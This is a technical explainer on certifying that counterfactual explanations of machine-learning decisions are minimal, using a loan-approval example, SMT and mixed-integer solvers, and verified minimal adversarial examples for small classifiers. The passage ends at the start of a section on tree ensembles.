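# Can Counterfactual Explanations Be Proved Minimal?

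## Counterfactuals, distance and what a guarantee of minimality says

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a single decision of a machine-learning model by describing an input close to the original that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the standard example. A bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant learns that she would have got the money with a salary €5,000 a year higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She learns something about how the model treated her and perhaps what to do next, but nothing about the model's inner workings, which may be far too complicated to describe.

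The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that a sentence of the form "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell applied this account to algorithmic decisions, with the European Union's data-protection law in view, and kept the word "closest". People therefore usually read a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that would have altered the decision.

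Anyone with access to the model can check that a proposed change works by making it and running the model. But calling it the smallest change that works means that every smaller change fails, including the ones nobody tried, and with continuous features there are infinitely many of them. Running the model a few thousand more times can't establish that. It takes a proof, which is hard to get for many models.

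The claim of minimality matters because a counterfactual with unnecessary changes can mislead. Freiesleben imagines two inputs that would both win approval: the nearest one, and one slightly further away that differs from it only in the applicant's gender. Gender has no effect on the decision, but an applicant who saw only the further input would see gender among the things she apparently had to change.

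### One optimisation problem, two literatures

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a list of feature values such as income and savings, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here approve or refuse. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the answer switches. Finding the nearest counterfactual means solving this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to f(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ C

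Here d measures distance, y′ is the class the person wants, and C is the set of inputs that meet any further constraints, such as that age may not decrease or that x′ must resemble real data. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, define the nearest counterfactual this way, as the closest input that receives a different output. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, replace d with a general cost and note that the formulation remains very popular in practice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews explainers that compare candidates by distance and finds that they share a single definition but use different distances.

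With more than two classes, the choice of y′ also matters. Freiesleben describes a rejected applicant who wants premium-client terms, not just a loan. Ordinary acceptance may be much nearer to the applicant than premium status, so the applicant can't infer the distance to one from a proof about the distance to the other.

Research on adversarial examples studies the same problem for a hostile purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) formulates both problems. A counterfactual search minimises the cost of moving to an input with the desired class, while an attack minimises the size of a perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. The two formulations differ only in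 notation, and *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the two problems can become equivalent in limiting cases.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different things. By his definitions, an adversarial example must be misclassified but need only be close to the original input, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible and may be classified correctly or not. A classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer therefore still has counterfactuals, such as the nearest 9 to a given handwritten 3, but no adversarial examples. Karimi and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since a counterfactual should be something a person could act on and an adversarial change should be something a person can't see. Neither distinction affects a proof of minimality,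 because the optimisation problem doesn't include the true label. A proof that no smaller change flips the output applies whether the change is a helpful suggestion or a successful attack.

Here, *adversarial-path analysis*, which is not a standard technical term, means explaining a decision by searching for a short route from the input to a point where the decision changes. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) takes roughly this approach. It trains one neural network to imitate the model and a second to produce, for any input, a small shift that changes the imitation's output. The shift should point towards the nearest decision boundary, but nothing in the method proves that it does. The second network learns from the imitation, with a loss summed over the whole training set, so even flawless training would not guarantee a minimal shift for the original model at a particular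 input.

*Minimal-intervention analysis* explains an output by the smallest set of variables or components whose change would alter it. The size of the set is the number of its members, regardless of how much each one changes.

### One applicant, several smallest changes

Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income + savings is at least 10, with both amounts in units of €10,000. An applicant has income 3 and savings 2. Her score is 8, which is 2 points short, so the bank refuses. What is the smallest change that would get her the loan?

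It depends on which distance one uses, and four are common. L0 counts the features that change, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. The changes in each row below bring her score to exactly 10.

| Change in income, savings | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.8, +0.4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
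| +0.667, +0.667 | 2 | 1.333 | 0.943 | 0.667 |
| 0, +2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under L1 the best row is the first, which raises income by 1 and leaves savings alone. Under L2 it is the second, which raises income twice as much as savings. Under L-infinity it is the third, which raises both equally. The same person therefore gets three different pieces of advice from the same rule, each the smallest change under its own distance. The minima (1, 0.894 and 0.667) can't be compared with one another because they are measured with different distances, so 0.667 under L-infinity is not a smaller change than 1 under L1.

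The table doesn't show that no better row exists. For a linear model a short formula does, and Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, built a method for separating two sets of points on a closed form of this kind. Write w for the weights, here (2, 1), and δ for the change. The score rises by w · δ, that is, by 2 × the change in income plus the change in savings. The *dual norm* of w, as *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it, is the largest value that w · δ can reach while δ has length at most 1. In other words, it is the most score one can buy with one unit of distance. So

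least distance = shortfall ÷ dual norm of the weights.

In each case, the minimal distance is the 2 points needed divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the most points that one unit of distance can add. Under L1, changing only income, the feature with the larger weight, adds the most, 2 points, so the distance is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Under L2, moving in the direction of the weights adds the most, √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.236 points, so the distance is 2 ÷ 2.236 = 0.894. Under L-infinity, every feature can move by a full unit within one unit of distance, which adds 2 + 1 = 3 points, so the distance is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.667.

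*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the formula with a picture. A ball around the applicant, round under L2 and square under L-infinity, grows until it first touches the line where the score equals 10. Its radius is then the least distance, and the point of contact is the nearest counterfactual.

The formula does not cover L0, because L0 is not a true norm. By inspection, the minimum under L0 is 1, since changing either income or savings alone is enough. L0 counts an income rise of 1 and an income rise of 50 equally, as one changed feature, so its minimum gives the number of features that must change but not the size of the changes.

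L1 distance still depends on the units of each feature. Karimi and colleagues divide each numerical change by the range of its feature, so that incomes and savings become comparable. Suppose incomes in the bank's data span 10 units and savings span 40. The income rise of 1 then becomes a distance of 0.1 and the savings rise of 2 becomes 0.05, so the nearest counterfactual changes from "earn more" to "save more", even though the model and the applicant are the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many other distances in use, including Gower, Mahalanobis and cosine, and notes that the choice strongly affects results. "The smallest change" has no meaning until someone states a distance, including its scaling, and a proof of minimality doesn't determine which distance to choose.

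### Valid, locally minimal, nearly minimal, minimal

People say "minimal counterfactual" for at least four different things.

The weakest guarantee is that the counterfactual is *valid*, meaning that it produces the desired output and satisfies the constraints. Raising the applicant's savings by 2 is valid, and so is raising her income by 50.

A counterfactual is *locally minimal* if no valid input in its immediate neighbourhood is closer to the original. Under the linear rule, a locally minimal counterfactual is also globally minimal. The approved inputs form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, and as Justin and colleagues point out, any local minimum of a convex problem is a global one. This can fail if the bank also accepts anyone with savings of at least 2.5. The applicant, with savings of 2, is still rejected. Under L1 distance, the old counterfactual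 of raising her income by 1 is still locally minimal, because any small step from there that brings her closer to her current position loses the loan. But raising her savings by 0.5 would also get her approved, at half the distance. A search that started on the income side and improved its answer in small steps would stop at 1, with no sign that a closer counterfactual existed.

Two routes are enough to cause this, and a neural network can have many more. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues recommend starting from a sample of candidates to avoid getting stuck in local minima. That makes a bad answer less likely but doesn't rule one out.

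*Minimal within a tolerance* is a stronger statement. It means that no valid input is closer than the counterfactual by more than a stated amount, such as 0.01. *Globally minimal* means that no valid input is closer. Sometimes the statement with a tolerance is the strongest one possible. If the bank required a score of *more than* 10, there would be no nearest counterfactual, because for any score above 10, such as 10.1, a lower one, such as 10.01, would also qualify at a smaller distance.

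The most familiar search method complicates matters further, because it replaces the constrained problem with a different one. In the version that Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set out, Wachter's objective is to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f now returns a number and λ sets how much the output counts against the distance. Try it on the original loan rule, with the score as f, 10 as the target and L1 as the distance. Raising income by t gives λ(2 − 2t)² + t, which is least at t = 1 − 1/(8λ). With λ = 1 the income rise is 0.875 and the score 9.75, a refusal. With λ = 10 the score is 9.975, also a refusal, and no finite λ reaches 10. One can aim past the threshold instead, at 10.5 for example, but then λ = 1 gives a rise of 1.125, an eighth more than necessary. So even a perfect minimum of this objective need not be a nearest counterfactual. The method alternates between minimising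 and raising λ for this reason, and with a target of exactly 10 that process creeps up on the answer without arriving.

Artelt and colleagues describe most existing methods as heuristics that usually return a valid counterfactual but cannot guarantee that it is the best. *CONFEX* (2025) criticizes gradient-based search more strongly, saying that it may return a poor counterfactual or find none where one exists. A heuristic may well find the exact minimum, but the user cannot tell whether it has.

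### Bounds from both sides

Every valid counterfactual, however it was found, gives an *upper bound* on the least distance. If raising savings by 2 changes the model's decision, the minimum L1 distance is at most 2. Upper bounds are easy to check, and more searching can only lower them.

A *lower bound* is a distance below which no counterfactual lies. Proving one requires an argument that covers every input closer than that distance, so a search that merely finds nothing is not enough. Justin and colleagues draw this contrast for attacks on neural networks. If an exact solver finds no adversarial example within the permitted radius, the model is provably robust there, whereas a heuristic attack that finds nothing may have missed one. A *certificate* is a proof of this exhaustive kind, usually a proven lower bound on distance. The *optimality gap* is the difference between the distance of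 the best counterfactual found and the proven lower bound. When the gap is zero, that counterfactual is a global minimum.

For the original loan rule, raising income by 1 flips the decision, so the L1 minimum is at most 1. Changes that total less than 1 raise the score by less than 2, which is not enough to flip the decision, so the minimum is also at least 1.

Where no formula exists, one can narrow down the minimum cost by asking yes-or-no questions. Artelt and colleagues ask, in general form, whether there is a counterfactual with cost at most k. Karimi and colleagues turn this question into a binary search, testing the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound at each step. If the answer is yes, the search produces a counterfactual and the upper bound comes down. If the answer is no, the search produces a proof that no counterfactual exists within that cost, and the lower bound goes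 up.

For the loan under L1, starting from the savings-only answer puts the minimum distance between 0 and 2. The first question is whether there is a counterfactual within 1, and there is one, which raises income by 1. The next three questions find none within 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, which leaves a gap of 0.125. The first question had already turned up the best possible counterfactual, and the later ones served only to prove that nothing was much closer. Further questions keep halving the gap but never close it, which is why Karimi and colleagues guarantee a counterfactual within a tolerance ε of the nearest. The tolerance can be as small as one likes, and making it a thousand times smaller takes only about ten more questions, though that count doesn't include how long each question takes to answer.

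*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) also describes a way to get lower bounds, using a search that keeps a lower bound on the distance to any counterfactual in each unexplored region. The search stops once none of these bounds is smaller than the best distance found. Davenport and Romberg's lecture notes on optimisation derive a lower bound from the *dual function*, which is constructed from the original problem and never exceeds its true minimum. Such a bound can be correct but far below the minimum, so a wide optimality gap may mean that the counterfactual is poor, or that it is excellent and the bound is weak.

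Proving that the nearest counterfactual lies at distance r also proves that every input closer than r gets the same decision as the original. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses this fact in one of its proofs. The applicant's certificate under L1 therefore shows that no combination of changes to income and savings totalling less than 1 would have reversed her refusal. Robustness researchers want the same kind of guarantee for perturbed images, so the tools they build to get it can also be used for counterfactuals.

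The certificate holds for one model, one input, one target class, one distance and one set of constraints. Tightening the constraints leaves a lower bound true but can make it less useful, because added constraints only remove candidates. For example, if the applicant can't change her income, her nearest counterfactual is to raise her savings by 2, at distance 2, and the old lower bound of 1 still holds. Loosening the constraints can make a bound false, so a proof with income fixed that nothing lies nearer than 2 no longer holds once income can change.

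There can also be more than one minimum. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a model with three yes-or-no features that outputs yes if the first two are both present or if the third is present. For an input with only the first feature, adding either the second or the third flips the output, and both changes have size 1. On the philosophers' reading, which considers all the closest worlds, the full explanation is "the second or the third", so a method that returns only one of them gives half the explanation. Listing every tied minimum can take a lot of computation, and with continuous features there may be infinitely many. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, break such ties by preferring the counterfactual that applies to more cases, and report a single winner in over 80 per cent of cases across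 12 datasets.

Researchers disagree about how much proving minimality is worth. Karimi and colleagues represent the view that a solver can and should certify the smallest change. Ignatiev and colleagues would rather guarantee which features have to change, using sets from which no feature can be removed, and their kind of counterfactual needs no distance measure. Those who rely on heuristics, including Chapman-Rounds and colleagues, consider a fast answer good enough if it is probably close to the minimum. Others, with Lim and colleagues partly in agreement, think a certified minimum is the wrong goal, because a change can be provably the smallest and still explain little or be of no use to the person who receives it.

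## How solvers prove that no smaller change exists

Certified counterfactuals are useful because an applicant can't tell from the bank's advice alone whether a smaller change would have been enough. If the bank tells her to earn €20,000 more when €10,000 would have been enough, she does twice the necessary work. Karimi and colleagues also want a method to return a counterfactual for every person and to respect constraints such as a fixed age. Their method, MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations), uses a solver that, given enough time, either finds a counterfactual within a stated distance or proves that there is none.

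### From a model to a formula

MACE relies on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Engineers use SMT solvers to check software, and a trained model is software.

Karimi and colleagues first translate the model into a formula that holds for an input and an output exactly when the model gives that output for that input. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes one clause, such as "the first feature is 1, the third is above 0, and the output is refuse". The formula joins these clauses with "or". In a neural network, every hidden unit gets its own clause. The networks in this section use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU receives a weighted sum x and outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output y satisfies

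(y = x and x ≥ 0) or (y = 0 and x < 0)

MACE translates the distance and the constraints in the same way. "Age stays the same" becomes an equation, and "age does not fall" becomes an inequality. Joining all these parts with "and" gives a formula that has a solution exactly when an allowed counterfactual exists within distance d. The "model-agnostic" in MACE's name means that it can handle many types of model, but it still needs access to every weight and threshold to do the translation.

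For the loan, write a for the change in income and b for the change in savings. Under L1 the formula is

2(3 + a) + (2 + b) ≥ 10 and |a| + |b| ≤ d

MACE's binary search starts with the range 0 to 4. It finds solutions at 2 and 1 but none at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, so the minimum is again between 0.875 and 1.

No counterfactual exists within 0.875, because the two conditions contradict each other. The first simplifies to 2a + b ≥ 2. But 2a + b can't exceed 2(|a| + |b|), which the second limits to 1.75. This argument can cover infinitely many values of a and b because it doesn't test any of them. An SMT solver looks for such contradictions mechanically, and when it returns "unsatisfiable" it has constructed a proof, which is why Karimi and colleagues treat the answer as a certificate. If the solver hits a time limit instead, there is no proof for the current threshold, but the bounds from earlier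 thresholds still hold.

MACE scales all distances to between 0 and 1, and the number of solver calls grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. Ten calls are enough for a tolerance of 0.001, and seventeen for 0.00001. Under L0, the search can find the exact minimum distance. With 12 features, the scaled L0 distance changes in steps of 1/12, so any tolerance smaller than that leaves only one possible value.

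### MACE on three datasets

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE in 2020 on Adult (census records of 45,222 people), Credit (29,623 credit-card customers) and COMPAS (5,278 criminal defendants). For each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest (a vote among many trees), a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 10 units each. They explained 500 unfavourable predictions for each combination of model, dataset and distance measure.

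MACE returned a plausible counterfactual every time, as its design guarantees. Actionable Recourse, a competing integer program for linear models by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), covered everyone in two of the three datasets, but on Adult it covered only 18 per cent of people under L1 and 0.4 per cent under L-infinity. Much of this shortfall looks like a limitation of the software, since the published code dropped the more complicated categorical features, and Adult has many of them.

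On average, MACE's counterfactuals were 70.2 per cent closer than those of the competing methods on Adult, 75.4 per cent closer on Credit and 21.1 per cent closer on COMPAS. These averages are a weak comparison because one competitor just picks the nearest person in the dataset who got a different prediction. Against Actionable Recourse under L1, the reductions in distance were 5, 42 and 10 per cent. Even these reductions are odd, since Actionable Recourse uses an integer program for a linear model, which should also find a minimum. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because Karimi and colleagues had to round the competitor's answers to whole numbers and valid categories, which can move them away from the minimum the solver found.

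For the decision tree on Credit under L1, tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 increased MACE's advantage over the nearest-person method from 66 to 96 per cent. Many of the true minima must therefore have been far smaller than 0.001. A counterfactual could meet the guarantee of being "within 0.001 of the nearest" and still be several times as far away as necessary.

The best argument for certification in these experiments is a result about age. For the random forest on Adult, the nearest counterfactual under L1 changed the person's age in 20.4 per cent of cases. When Karimi and colleagues reran those cases with age held fixed, the distance to the nearest counterfactual doubled on average. Both distances are within a proven tolerance of the minimum, so the increase shows that the forest's predictions depend heavily on age. An auditor could use that result but would have trouble getting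 it without certification, because with a heuristic the increase might only reflect a poor second search.

This took a lot of computing time, especially for neural networks. The table gives the mean time per explanation for the fastest and slowest combinations of dataset and distance, at a tolerance of 0.00001 on a single processor of that era.

| Model | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7 seconds | 25 seconds |
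| Decision tree | 9 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Random forest | 17 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 100 seconds | 44,470 seconds |

The slowest figure, more than 12 hours for one person's explanation, comes from a network with 20 hidden units on the Adult dataset under L1. The fastest network figure comes from COMPAS under L0. Looking up the nearest person in the dataset never took more than 8 seconds on average. Karimi and colleagues point out that users can stop MACE early, and that in many cases it had by then found a closer counterfactual than its competitors, in less time. Stopping early leaves a wider gap between the two bounds.

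The network is slow to check because each ReLU's clause contains an "or". The solver may have to consider both cases for every unit, and 20 units have 2²⁰ combinations of cases, slightly over a million. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) set out to avoid checking most of these combinations.

### One switch per unit

They use mixed-integer linear programming, which minimises a linear cost subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Ustun and colleagues (2019) and Russell (2019) had already used such programs to find counterfactuals for linear models.

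A formula gives the least distance for a linear model if every feature can vary freely and continuously. But a person can't have half a loan or belong to two job categories, so a linear model with features like these may still need a solver. An integer program handles job categories by using one 0-or-1 variable for each category and requiring those variables to add up to 1.

Some programs go further and allow only a finite list of changes for each feature. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) does this for linear models, tree ensembles and small ReLU networks. The certificate then applies only to the listed changes. If the loan applicant could change income and savings only in steps of 0.4, her certified L1 minimum would be 1.2, although raising her income by 1 would get her the loan.

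A ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a 0-or-1 variable can switch between them. Suppose x, the input to the unit, is known to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that a switch s and four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

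y ≥ x

y ≥ 0

y ≤ u·s

y ≤ x − l(1 − s)

When s is 0, the third inequality requires y to be at most 0 and the second requires it to be at least 0, so y = 0. When s is 1, the fourth requires y to be at most x and the first requires it to be at least x, so y = x. Mohammadi and colleagues use this encoding, with one switch for each unit whose output could be either 0 or x.

### Branch and bound

To see what a solver does with the switches, give the bank a slightly more complicated rule. It now adds a bonus of 3 points for every unit of savings above 3. The applicant, who has savings of 2, needs

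2a + b + 3y ≥ 2

where y is the output of a ReLU with input x = b − 1. Raising savings by 2 would certainly get her the loan, so the solver can ignore any larger change. That keeps b between −2 and 2, and x between −3 and 1.

Integer-programming solvers use a method called *branch and bound*. The solver begins by letting s take any value from 0 to 1, including fractions. This makes the problem much easier and only adds candidates, so the relaxed problem's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. In the example, s = 0.5 permits y = 0.5 even when b = 0, where a real ReLU would output 0. The applicant gets 1.5 bonus points for savings she doesn't have, and an income rise of 0.25 supplies the rest. The bank would refuse her if she made only this change, but 0.25 is still a correct lower bound.

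The solver then branches by fixing the switch. With s = 0 there is no bonus, and the minimum is again an income rise of 1. With s = 1 she must save enough to reach the bonus, and the smallest change that does so is a savings rise of 1.25. There are no other cases, so the overall minimum is 1.

With more units, the solver can skip most of the cases. Suppose the network has 20 undecided units and the solver already has a counterfactual at distance 1. It fixes one unit's switch, relaxes the other 19 and gets a lower bound of 1.25. Any counterfactual in that branch must be farther away than the one already found, so the solver discards all 2¹⁹ combinations, more than half a million, without checking them individually.

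How often this works depends on the bounds l and u. If the only known bounds on x were −30 and 10, the relaxed problem would allow y = 7.25, and so give the applicant 21.75 bonus points, with no change in savings. The lower bound would then be 0, which is useless. Justin and colleagues say more generally that how closely an integer program's relaxation follows the real problem often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does.

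Tighter bounds can remove a switch. If the solver searches only within distance 1, b can't exceed 1, so x can't exceed 0. The bonus unit then outputs 0 throughout the region, and the solver can replace it with 0.

Mohammadi and colleagues build their search around this effect. They first look within a very small distance of the person and double that distance until they find a counterfactual. Then they run a binary search on the last interval. A loan search starting at 0.125 would go on to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the bonus unit would be off every time. A binary search over the whole range from 0 to 4 would begin at 2, where the solver has to consider the unit both on and off.

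Interval arithmetic computes the bounds quickly by going through the network layer by layer and assuming the worst for each unit separately, but the bounds can be too wide. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, two inputs each lie between −1 and 2. One unit adds them, giving a value between −2 and 4, and another adds them and flips the sign, giving a value between −4 and 2. The output is the sum of the two units, so it is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −6 and 6 because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs. Solving two small optimisation problems for each unit, one for its largest possible value and one for its smallest, captures this dependence and gives exactly 0 here.

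Tjeng and colleagues measured how much such details affect solving time. On an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, they checked whether any adversarial example lay within an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of those near the one in question, it took 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric bound, as several earlier methods had done, it took 4,598 seconds. All three versions are exact, so the differences in time come entirely from how much the solver could rule out in advance.

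### Certified counterfactuals for neural networks

Mohammadi and colleagues tried three ways of using these ideas:

- MIP-SAT computes bounds, removes every ReLU whose state they settle, and passes what remains to MACE's SMT solver.
- MIP-EXP stays with integer programming. At each distance it pushes the network's output towards the desired class, and stops once the decision flips or it has proved that the decision can't flip.
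- MIP-OBJ drops the outer search and minimises distance directly, which means that its bounds have to cover the whole range of inputs.

The experiments used the same three datasets as MACE and again a network with two layers of 10 units, with 500 people in each setting. The distances matched MACE's, as they should if both methods find the minimum, and the run times were much shorter. The two methods that rely only on integer programming also solved L2 problems on Adult and Credit that neither MACE nor MIP-SAT could solve. The comparison covers only people for whom every method finished. MACE and MIP-SAT ran out of time on some of the others, so the real difference in speed is probably larger than reported.

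More surprisingly, MIP-OBJ was faster on this small network than DiCE with its default settings. DiCE is a heuristic by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) that follows the gradient of the model's output. MIP-OBJ also found closer counterfactuals and returned one for everyone, while DiCE failed for 2 of the 500 people in Adult. At this size, then, the guarantee took no extra time. That changed as the networks grew. On Adult and Credit, DiCE's run time grew more slowly with width and depth than those of the certified methods, though its counterfactuals were much further away.

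Larger networks also exposed a weakness in the guarantee. On COMPAS, as Mohammadi and colleagues added layers, MIP-OBJ returned valid counterfactuals for 99.1 per cent of people on average and MIP-EXP for 93.7 per cent, against 96.4 per cent for DiCE. Both integer-programming methods should in theory reach 100 per cent, but numerical instability caused some failures. Z3, the SMT solver behind MACE, calculates with exact fractions, but Gurobi, the integer-programming solver, uses rounded decimals, and small rounding errors can add up in a deep network. Some counterfactuals were also further away than they should have been. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest running both methods and comparing the results, which is sensible but implies that one run alone isn't a proof. Running the real model on a counterfactual shows whether it is valid, but there is no similarly quick way to check the lower bound.

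### Provably minimal adversarial examples

Robustness researchers were the first to certify minima. Around 2017, they kept publishing defences against adversarial examples that withstood every known attack but then failed against a new one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead, because no future attack can find a closer one.

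Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a *verifier* for ReLU networks. A verifier is a program that either proves a property of a model for every input in a region or returns an input that breaks it. They started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong heuristic, and ran a binary search down to a precision of 0.001. Their network had three layers of 24 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 97 per cent accuracy. They tried to turn each of 10 images into each of the 9 other digits, which makes 90 searches. They then repeated the searches on a second network that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers generate attacks and train the network to resist them.

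The distances below are averages over the searches that finished.

| Network and distance | Finished, of 90 | Attack | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

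These results support arguments both for and against certification. If we leave out the row with only 6 results, the attack came within about 12 per cent of the minimum on average, which is good for a method that doesn't prove minimality. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent lower than what the attack found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network under L-infinity, it was between 21 and 47 per cent lower. The attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Restarting from random nearby points didn't help much. Taking a small step towards the true minimum did, but that requires already knowing the minimum. The attack's average accuracy doesn't help someone who receives a single counterfactual that is far from minimal.

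The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because some searches did not finish. On the standard network under L-infinity, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished searches but 0.063 across all 90. The verifier mostly finished when an adversarial example was close by, so the 11.6 per cent figure describes the easier cases and may not hold for the rest.

Certification settled the question about the defence, at least for this small network. Carlini and colleagues compared the two networks on the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both. Adversarial training increased the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2, but in 7 of the 35 cases the minimum shrank, by 12.8 per cent on average. Attacks alone could have suggested both findings, but could not have ruled out that a better attack would reverse them.

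Tjeng and colleagues then used their four inequalities to find minimal adversarial examples two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, on digit classifiers with two or three layers of 20 units. They also compared their exact minima with lower bounds from *incomplete* verifiers, which are faster because they analyze an approximation of the network. Under L-infinity, the best of those bounds was less than half the true minimum, so the bounds are valid but weak certificates.

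Their most famous result is for a network with 107,496 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. For each image, they checked only whether any adversarial example lay within an L-infinity distance of 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale of brightness. They didn't compute minimum distances for this network. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31 per cent of the images. Within such a small region, the bounds settled the state of all but about 1,900 of the ReLUs on average. The network had also been trained to be easy to certify.

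Training can greatly change how long a check takes. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with identical architectures of 4,804 ReLUs each, one trained with certification in mind and the other trained against attacks. At a distance of 0.1, the first had about 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to check, compared with about 546 and 136 seconds for the second. A bank could therefore make its counterfactuals easier to certify by training its model with certification in mind, though none of these experiments tested that on loan decisions.

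Checking whether a change exists within a small distance is also much easier than finding the smallest change, which may lie far away, where the bounds are loose. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) tested both kinds of problem. For minimal L1 adversarial examples, with no limit on the distance, only the smaller digit classifiers were manageable. Solvers handled more of these problems, and in less time, with newer encodings of the ReLU than with the four inequalities.

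## Exact counterfactuals for tree ensembles

Solvers can certify counterfactuals for tree ensembles much faster than for neural networks, often in a few seconds. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the data, and in a boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, note that these models are still among the best predictors for data in tables, such as credit records. Heuristics can also return counterfactuals for them that are several times as far away as necessary. The case for certification is therefore probably strongest for tree ensembles.

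### Why a forest is constant on boxes

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 4, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. If an input changes without crossing any threshold, it reaches the same leaf in every tree, so the forest's decision can't change.

Suppose the bank replaces its old rule with a forest of three trees, each with a single question, and approves a loan when at least two trees vote for it:

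- Tree A votes to approve if income is above 4.
- Tree B votes to approve if savings are above 3.
- Tree C votes to approve if income is above 6.

The applicant still has income 3 and savings 2, so she gets no votes. The thresholds cut income into three intervals and savings into two, which makes six boxes. The forest approves everyone in three of them.

| Box | Income | Savings | Votes to approve | L1 distance from the applicant |
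|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 4, up to 6 | above 3 | A, B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | above 6 | up to 3 | A, C | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 3 | above 6 | above 3 | A, B, C | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Moving each feature that lies outside a box's range to the nearest edge of that range, and leaving the others unchanged, gives the nearest point in the box, called the applicant's *projection* onto it. There are infinitely many approved inputs, but they all lie in one of the three boxes, so finding the nearest counterfactual only requires comparing the distances to three projections. The nearest is in box 1, which she reaches by raising her income and her savings by 1 each.

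For the same reason, a solver can divide each feature into intervals at the thresholds without losing exactness. The forest treats incomes of 4.5 and 5.5 identically, so the solver only needs to consider the value in each interval that is closest to the applicant's current income.

An income of exactly 4 doesn't win tree A's vote, so solvers require a tiny fixed step past the threshold. The distances in this example leave that step out.

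Six boxes are easy to check by hand, but a realistic forest has far too many. A tree of depth 5 has up to 31 questions, so 100 such trees have up to 3,100. If those 3,100 questions used different thresholds and were spread evenly over ten features, they would divide the input space into more than 10²⁴ boxes. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* that the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of leaves, and they search only the boxes that contain real data points. An exact method must also rule out the other boxes without checking each one individually.

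### Three ways to hand a forest to a solver

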